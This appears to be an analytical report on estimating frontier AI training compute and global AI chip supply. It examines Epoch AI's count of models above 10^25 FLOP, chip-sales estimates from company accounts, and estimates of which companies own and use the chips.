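Epoch AI used these methods to list the models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such a run, then searched leaderboards and popular downloads for models from other developers. It found 33 models and could not rule out another 22, though it thought they were probably below the threshold. In late November 2026 the list still had 33 models, the newest from mid-2025, and no later count seems to exist.

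Epoch AI has since published a table with its capability index that lists training compute values above 10^25 FLOP for three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Adding them would bring the count to 36, if none of them shares a base model with an earlier entry. But the table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026. The true number must be considerably higher than 36.

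Even the original count of 33 is uncertain. Eight of the models have no compute estimate and were included because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the 25 with an estimate, nine are below 2 × 10^25, so if all the estimates were double the true values, the count would fall to 24. If all 22 of the uncertain models were above the threshold, the count would rise from 33 to 55.

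These extremes are unlikely. Four of the nine models just above the threshold have high-precision estimates, because their developers published the training compute or the inputs for calculating it. The other five are Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Inflection-2.5 and a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Inflection-2.5 is especially close to the threshold. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25.

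Random errors would partly cancel out, as some models moved above the threshold and others moved below it. But an assumption about utilization or efficiency that is wrong for one model is probably wrong for many in the same direction, so those errors would not cancel out. The table below shows how a factor of two in either direction affects individual models.

| Model | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Half | Double | Threshold in doubt |
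|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 4.2 | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | Neither |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 13 | 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 | 10^26 |

The count also depends on which releases are treated as separate models. Epoch AI does not count a new version of a model already on the list, yet it includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three entries. It says o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the three entries share one large pretraining run.

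Forecasts inherit these problems. In May 2025 Epoch AI identified Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 operations and projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The date of the first forecast is nearly here, and nobody outside the companies can check it properly, because so many of the relevant models have no estimate. (What this means for research on thresholds is a question for later.)

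### Why newer models are harder to estimate

Until 2024, an estimator could ignore almost all the compute used after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that shapes how they behave. Developers then learned to train models to reason through problems by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. This let them get large gains from using more compute in post-training.

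Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 and grew at that rate, it would have matched pretraining by May 2025. Actual models may not have followed this path, but it shows how quickly an estimate that covers only the pretraining tokens could go from nearly complete to half the true total.

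Hardware-based estimates can overstate the compute used in reinforcement learning. During this stage, chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining at MiniMax and Z.ai. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Someone who applied the usual 40% utilization to a run that achieved 5% would overestimate its compute eightfold.

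Benchmark scores have become a poor guide to training compute. A reasoning model can score higher by working longer on each question, which uses compute when the model is run but none in training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques also let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. A curve fitted to older models would therefore greatly overestimate the training compute of reasoning models, so Epoch AI does not impute it for them. There is then no method for estimating the training compute of a reasoning model if its developer discloses nothing and details of its hardware have not leaked.

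Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. It labels the estimate "Speculative", which allows for anything from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27. The top of this range is hard to believe. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

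Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and chose to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. But Epoch's published benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is slightly below its estimate for GPT-5. The conclusion is consistent only with the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5, so anyone who ranks the two models by the published figures may get the order wrong.

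DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, is a much more open model, but it is no clearer whether it exceeds the EU threshold. DeepSeek released the weights, so anyone can count the parameters, but the weights do not show how long the model was trained or on how much data. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold, and labels the estimate "Likely", which implies a range from about 10^24 to 10^26. An additional 3 × 10^23 operations, from reinforcement learning or a slightly larger dataset, would bring the estimate up to the threshold.

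Distillation and synthetic data (text that another model wrote) also distort the estimates. A student model's scores partly reflect its teacher's training, so imputation overstates the compute of the student's own run, while counting operations leaves out the compute used to generate the text. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Compute that Anthropic paid for may have improved MiniMax's models without appearing in any estimate for them.

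Many training runs never lead to a release. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These percentages are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed.

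A company could train a model above any of the thresholds and keep it for internal use, and the model would not appear in the database. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of a given time are likely to become public. But they may be released only months after training ends, and until then outsiders have no benchmark scores or parameter counts to work from.

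## Estimating chip shipments from company accounts

A developer can keep a training run secret, but the run still needs chips, and most companies that sell AI chips publish their revenue every quarter. Researchers can estimate how many chips of a given type a company sold by dividing its revenue from them by their approximate price. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset uses this method for Nvidia and AMD, and less direct ones for Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing. The dataset's *Methodology* explains the assumptions for each company and links to the code for several of the models, so outsiders can change an assumption and rerun those estimates.

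### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data center revenue separately from gaming and other products. It divides that revenue into networking and "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers that hold them. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many H100 and H200 chips Nvidia sold that year. (Epoch AI counts the two together as "Hopper" chips, because Nvidia does not report them separately.) The first step is to remove software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at 1% to 5% of compute revenue. The second is to estimate how much of the rest came from Hopper chips. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives say a good deal about the mix when they present quarterly results, and Hopper's share was about 80%. The last step is to divide by an average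 price, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is $28,200:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.8 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

Epoch AI's price range for 2024 runs from $25,000 to $32,000, which gives 3.2 million chips at the lower price and 2.5 million at the higher one. The 80% share for the H100 and H200 is also a little too high. Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, its next generation of chips, in the last quarter of that fiscal year, and about 13% of compute revenue came from the H20, the weaker chip it designed for China. That leaves about 76% for the H100 and H200, or 2.7 million chips. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's table also add up to 2.7 million for the calendar year 2024.

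Price is the least certain input because large buyers negotiate their own terms and Nvidia does not publish what they pay. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that the chip sold for $20,000 to $23,000. Some of these figures may describe different products, since Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone. Most customers buy their servers from other companies, such as Dell, so server sales raise Nvidia's average revenue per chip by much less than 38%. Epoch AI widened its price ranges instead of modeling this effect in detail.

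### A check against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many chips of each generation the company had shipped through October 2025, excluding China.

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

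(Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip package separately.)

The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips but not in computing power, because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate comes to 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's figures to 11.6 million, so the estimate is about 7% too low.

Rounding could explain the difference for Hopper but not for Blackwell, since an executive would be unlikely to round 5.1 million pieces of silicon up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests several other causes. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. It priced all Blackwell chips as the versions used in Nvidia's large rack systems, although some customers bought cheaper ones, and its Blackwell prices may be too high overall. For Hopper, it assumed no sales of the L40, a lesser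 data center chip, so any L40 revenue inflates its H100 count.

Huang's revenue figure is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's. Huang said the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million, close to Huang's number. Either the $100 billion is heavily rounded or some of the $126 billion came from something else, such as servers.

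The Hopper comparison is also not an independent test. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), staff found a bug in January 2026 that had made the Nvidia code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

Blackwell is the better test because Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for it, and the stated uncertainty for Blackwell was too small. For each quarter, Epoch AI's table gives a 95th percentile, a number it thinks sales have only a 5% chance of exceeding. Those upper limits add up to 2.97 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, less than Nvidia's figure of 3 million. An error of 15% is small compared with those in estimates of training compute, but Epoch AI has better evidence for Nvidia than for any other company.

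### Other chipmakers

AMD publishes a single revenue figure that combines its AI chips and its ordinary server processors. It has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, including more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year, and Epoch AI uses those two statements to estimate revenue for the other quarters. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of data center revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

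Google does not report how many TPUs it makes, but it buys them from Broadcom, a US chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. The purchases are therefore part of Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom chips made up 65% to 70% of its AI revenue. The other main buyer of custom chips, Meta, spent $987 million with Broadcom, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

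There is no reported price to divide this by, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make, from its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Epoch AI's central assumption, Google pays $12,500 for it. At 50% it pays $10,000, and at 65% it pays $14,300. Other analysts have put the price at $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000. For the same spending, a price of $8,000 instead of $12,000 would raise the estimated number of chips by 50%.

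An even larger uncertainty is which generations of TPUs Google bought. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI revised its model so that production switches faster from one generation to the next. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%, because more of them were now assumed to be from recent generations.

Isolating Google's share has become harder since then. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says that in September 2026 Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for one quarter, more than it had earned in all of 2025. By then it was shipping TPUs to Anthropic as well as Google, and custom chips to OpenAI and Meta. You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and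 third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their computing power doubled. The part of the growth in computing power that comes from newer models depends on the same kind of assumption that changed the earlier estimate by 36%.

Estimates of chip numbers can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of them. It based this mainly on two data center sites that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Using satellite images and company statements, it estimated that the sites held about a million chips by the end of 2025, then scaled this up with rough guesses about how many of Amazon's chips were elsewhere. Epoch AI wrote in a note in the dataset that it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and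 Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

Even that disclosure is ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and it covers only one chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received between 200,000 and a million of the older Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, and it left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence. Each older chip has about 30% of the rated speed of a Trainium2, so the older chips matter less than the same number of Trainium2s would.

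Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and instead combines other analysts' estimates. The best-known Ascend chips are the 910B and the newer 910C, which is more than twice as fast. The table gives estimates for 2025, converted to H100e with the chip speeds Epoch AI uses.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
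| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | at most 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis nearly agree on the number of Huawei chips but not on the mix, so their estimates of computing power differ by about 40%. The Commerce Department's figure is far below both. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei had also used silicon imported from TSMC. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis's estimate because the work behind it is much more detailed. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents excludes both Bernstein's estimate and the Commerce Department's. However, Epoch AI warns in the dataset that its ranges for the number of Huawei chips are "relatively unprincipled".

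Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei but, unlike Huawei, publishes how many chips it sells. In its annual report, it gave sales of 117,436 chips in 2025 across all its products. To isolate its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centers, which it estimated from that segment's revenue. This leaves about 110,000 chips, at an average price of about $8,500.

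The price used in the subtraction is doubtful. Epoch AI assumed that all of the roughly 25,000 chips Cambricon made in 2024 were Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,900 it sold that year were the small kind, although some could have been older stock of either type. Any error has little effect on the 2025 count, which would be only 7% higher without the subtraction. The chip's speed is less certain than the number sold. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.26 H100e per chip, Cambricon's 2025 output comes to about 29,000 H100e, around a twentieth of Huawei's.

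### Checking the totals against memory and packaging

If the sales estimates were far too high, the chips in them would need more parts than the world's factories could make. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset tests this for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Two parts matter most. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and CoWoS is TSMC's process for joining the two in one package. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this dataset calculates the memory that each designer used as follows:

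memory used = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Yield, the share of packages that survive the packaging process, matters because a failed package wastes the memory in it. Epoch AI assumes the factory used the parts about two months before the sale, and counts them at that date. It then compares the result with total supply, which it estimates from memory makers' revenue and from reports of TSMC's monthly packaging capacity.

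The four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. These figures limit how far the sales estimates could be too low. If the four companies had made 15% more chips of every type than estimated, they would have needed all of the packaging capacity and more memory than existed. The check is much weaker against overestimates, because Epoch AI can't tell how much of any leftover capacity went to other companies and how much sat idle. The supply of ordinary processor silicon provides almost no limit, since the four designers used only about 10% of the advanced supply.

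The leftover has nevertheless matched outside events at least once. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go into the four designers' chips. The United States was about to restrict sales of this memory to China, and Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone exported about 7 million stacks to China in December. The leftover fell to 15% in the next quarter.

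The check can't settle the dispute over Blackwell. At 192 to 288 gigabytes per chip and $10 to $20 per gigabyte, memory for the 460,000 chips missing from Epoch AI's estimate would have cost roughly $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion. The leftover for 2025 was about $3.5 billion, so both Epoch AI's figure and Nvidia's are possible.

Epoch AI also compares its results with those of outside analysts. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is larger for Google, where Epoch AI estimates 51,000 wafers and JP Morgan 70,000, though JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's custom chips. Some of the agreement is circular. For example, Epoch AI takes much of its estimate of TSMC's capacity from the industry site SemiWiki, then cites SemiWiki's market shares for AMD and Google as confirmation of its own.

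### What commercial trackers add

Many of these figures come from firms that sell them. Omdia and IDC are market research companies, and banks such as JP Morgan and HSBC produce estimates for investors. SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter and sells more detailed data, including an "Accelerator Model" of chip production. Researchers who don't subscribe see only what the firms give away or journalists report.

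Paid data can be well ahead of the public record. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in August 2025 that Google's TPU orders for 2026 had risen sharply, and in September that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. This suggests the firm has good sources among suppliers, although a company that sells forecasts has little reason to publicize its failed ones.

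Bank forecasts are sometimes more accurate than open estimates. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now estimates for 2024 gives 1.4 million, the number Amazon later announced. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million came 11 months after Morgan Stanley's forecast.

But without seeing the bank's method, nobody could have known in advance that its forecast deserved more trust than the others. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. A SemiAnalysis chart, combined with Amazon's disclosure, implies about 500,000. Epoch AI did not know how many of Omdia's 1.3 million were Trainium2s and how many were older, slower chips, so it could not tell where the two firms disagreed. Price estimates also differ. HSBC put a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at $2.6 million,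 while SemiAnalysis put it at $3.2 million to $3.5 million.

Secrecy about methods also makes agreement between trackers hard to interpret. Two trackers may report the same number because they reached it independently or because they talked to the same supplier. This problem also affects open datasets. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for most of its Huawei figures, some of its Nvidia prices and the timing of Amazon's deliveries, so errors in SemiAnalysis's paid data can carry over into Epoch AI's free data.

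### The global total

Epoch AI puts the total for all six companies at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold during that year. Most of its estimates for individual chips have a 90% interval of about 1.5 times in either direction. Applying that margin to the total gives a range of 13 million to 30 million. The uncertainty in the total is probably smaller, because errors for different companies partly cancel out and because Nvidia, for which the evidence is best, accounts for over 60% of the computing power.

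The total is now much larger. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would have reached roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

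The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI covered sales from 2022 onward, including the surge of 2023, and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Over three years, quarterly sales would multiply by 36 at that rate and by 16 at the rate from the later analysis.

The total leaves out several makers, including Intel, Microsoft, Cerebras and Meta, which said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips. Epoch AI thinks the omitted makers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on limited research and partly on its belief that it would have heard of any larger maker.

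### What happens before and after the sale

Sales figures exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. The components dataset includes these chips because they used memory and packaging. Estimates of how many chips the industry can produce should include them too.

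Buyers also need time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI assumes that customers can start using chips several months after Nvidia sells them. If the lag is three months, all the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, over a fifth of the 20 million H100e, would still have been idle at the end of the year.

The dataset does not subtract failed or retired chips, and estimates of how long a chip lasts range from about three to six years. This omission has made little difference so far, because the chips from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e, and removing all of them would reduce the total by only 8%. Retirements would matter more if growth slowed, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the total.

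Company accounts also record only the first sale. If a cloud company sells its old A100s to a smaller firm, the chips have a new owner and perhaps a new country, but Nvidia's revenue does not change. A chip smuggled into China is still recorded as an ordinary sale to its first buyer. The accounts do not give the address where a chip ends up. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it had mapped by September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

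## Estimating who owns the chips and who rents them

Sales figures do not show who ends up owning a chip or who uses it, and the owner and the user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Epoch AI therefore tracks owners and users in separate datasets, AI Chip Owners and AI Chip Users.

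### Dividing Nvidia's sales among owners

Through 2025, chips that cloud companies designed for themselves were easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, because it knows of no sales to anyone else. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia sells to many kinds of customers and does not publish a list.

Nvidia often reports what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. It put cloud companies at about 45% in mid-2024, and "large cloud service providers" at about 50% for most of the following year. Epoch AI takes the second phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported "slightly over 50%" for its top five customers, a group that also includes Meta. The percentage barely changed even though Meta buys about an eighth of Nvidia's output, so the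 other four companies' share must have fallen.

These statements do not divide the revenue among companies, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. Omdia counted chips instead and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch AI averages such estimates and divides the result by 0.88, the data center share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

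| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024 | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7% to 8% |

The analysts' figures stop in early 2025, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The estimates for most of the chips therefore come from the right-hand column, which Epoch AI extrapolated. The four cloud companies' rounded shares in that column add up to about 46%, slightly less than Nvidia's own figure for most of the year.

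Capital spending provides a partial check on these estimates. Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so a 13% share means that Meta spent about $26 billion on Nvidia equipment. That is 36% of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending, a believable figure for a company building AI data centers. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia equipment made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than before, when AI was presumably driving the growth in that spending. But a rough model that estimated Nvidia purchases from capital spending gave 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check can show that a 25% share is implausible, since it would take up nearly 70% of Meta's capital spending, but it cannot distinguish 11% from 13%. It is even less useful for Google and Amazon, because Google also spends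 heavily on TPUs and Amazon on warehouses.

The last step converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. Large buyers pay less per chip, so they get more chips for the same money. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the adjustment is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If the largest buyers make up half the market and get a discount of 5% to 10%, they receive 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

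Google is estimated to be the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or a quarter of the world total. TPUs make up three quarters of its fleet.

### The chips without a named owner

The evidence is much better for CoreWeave, a smaller, publicly traded owner that rents out AI chips. It disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase is 1,472 watts per added GPU, close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from server specifications.

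In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power, which reached 850 megawatts in December, but not how many chips it had. Assuming that it bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, Epoch AI estimates that it was running 497,000 GPUs, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. Renting them out 80% of the time at typical prices would have brought in $4.9 billion that year, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. But the stated 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100 equivalents looks too narrow, because a cross-check against a large data center in Texas gave 734,000.

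The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing power Nvidia has sold. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, and xAI owns at least 3%. Roughly a quarter belongs to other owners, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, so that quarter amounts to more than 3 million, nearly twice as much as OpenAI was using.

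Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI", meaning projects to build a country's own AI capacity, brought in 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Many owners of those chips are probably cloud companies too, so the two groups overlap. Tesla is one of the few owners in the wider group to have published a number, saying it had 120,000 H100e for training.

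The missing names matter most for export controls. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips did not come from sales to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most known smuggling routes run through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The least public data therefore exists on the buyers that would most interest an enforcement agency. The total also does not show how concentrated the chips are. Three million H100e could make up 60 clusters of the size that the 2023 executive order required companies to report, or they could all be in clusters too small to report.

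### Converting OpenAI's power into chips

Estimates of who uses chips start from different evidence than estimates of who owns them, because a company that rents chips does not appear in Nvidia's sales. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To convert this to chips, Epoch AI first has to decide whether the 1.9 gigawatts is IT power or the facilities' total power, which it would have to divide by the PUE to get IT power. It gives IT power a 90% chance and total power a 10% chance. It doubts that the figure is total power partly because that would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e, which is surprisingly low. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, the median estimate is 1,950 megawatts.

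OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's mix of chips from Nvidia's sales. It assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia had sold outside China about three months earlier. This gives roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, along with some older A100s.

An H100 uses about 1,450 watts including its share of the server and other IT equipment, so a megawatt runs 688 of them. A Blackwell uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of Blackwells provides 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's assumed mix averages about 892:

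1,950 megawatts × 892 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The same power would give 1.34 million if all the chips were H100s and 2.36 million if they were all Blackwells.

A second method uses cloud spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI combines this year-end rate with rental prices to get a median estimate of 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The median corresponds to about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

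The two estimates are within 6% of each other, probably partly by luck, since the methods share few inputs and the intervals are wide. The estimates for the end of 2024 were much further apart, at 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Rounding the power figure to 0.6 gigawatts could explain only about 8 percentage points of that gap.

### Anthropic's capacity, according to OpenAI

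Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts because the memo may be biased. It assumes that about half of the power fed Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. The result is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

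Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $6.8 billion, based on press reports of $4.1 billion for training and a profit margin that implies $2.7 billion for serving customers. That is 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the memo puts Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's computing capacity were also 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the interval.

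Bias in the memo is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had more reason to understate a rival's capacity than to overstate it. Data center evidence also supports the higher estimate. Two Amazon sites probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainiums and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia chips. The two companies may also have counted costs or power differently.

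### Five developers compared

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
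| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures cover all chips a developer could use, including idle ones. The order of the first two developers is a guess because their intervals overlap almost completely. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips are at two well-documented sites in Memphis. The dataset's methodology gives a slightly different median for SpaceXAI of 635,000.

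DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies, which do not say how much of their compute the divisions get. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% of the total:

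5 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are mostly guesswork, and DeepMind's share of the total could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The share used by Meta's laboratory is also hard to estimate, because Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and analysts think this takes about half of its compute. Epoch AI calls its own range for the laboratory's share, 33% to 80%, "vibe-sy".

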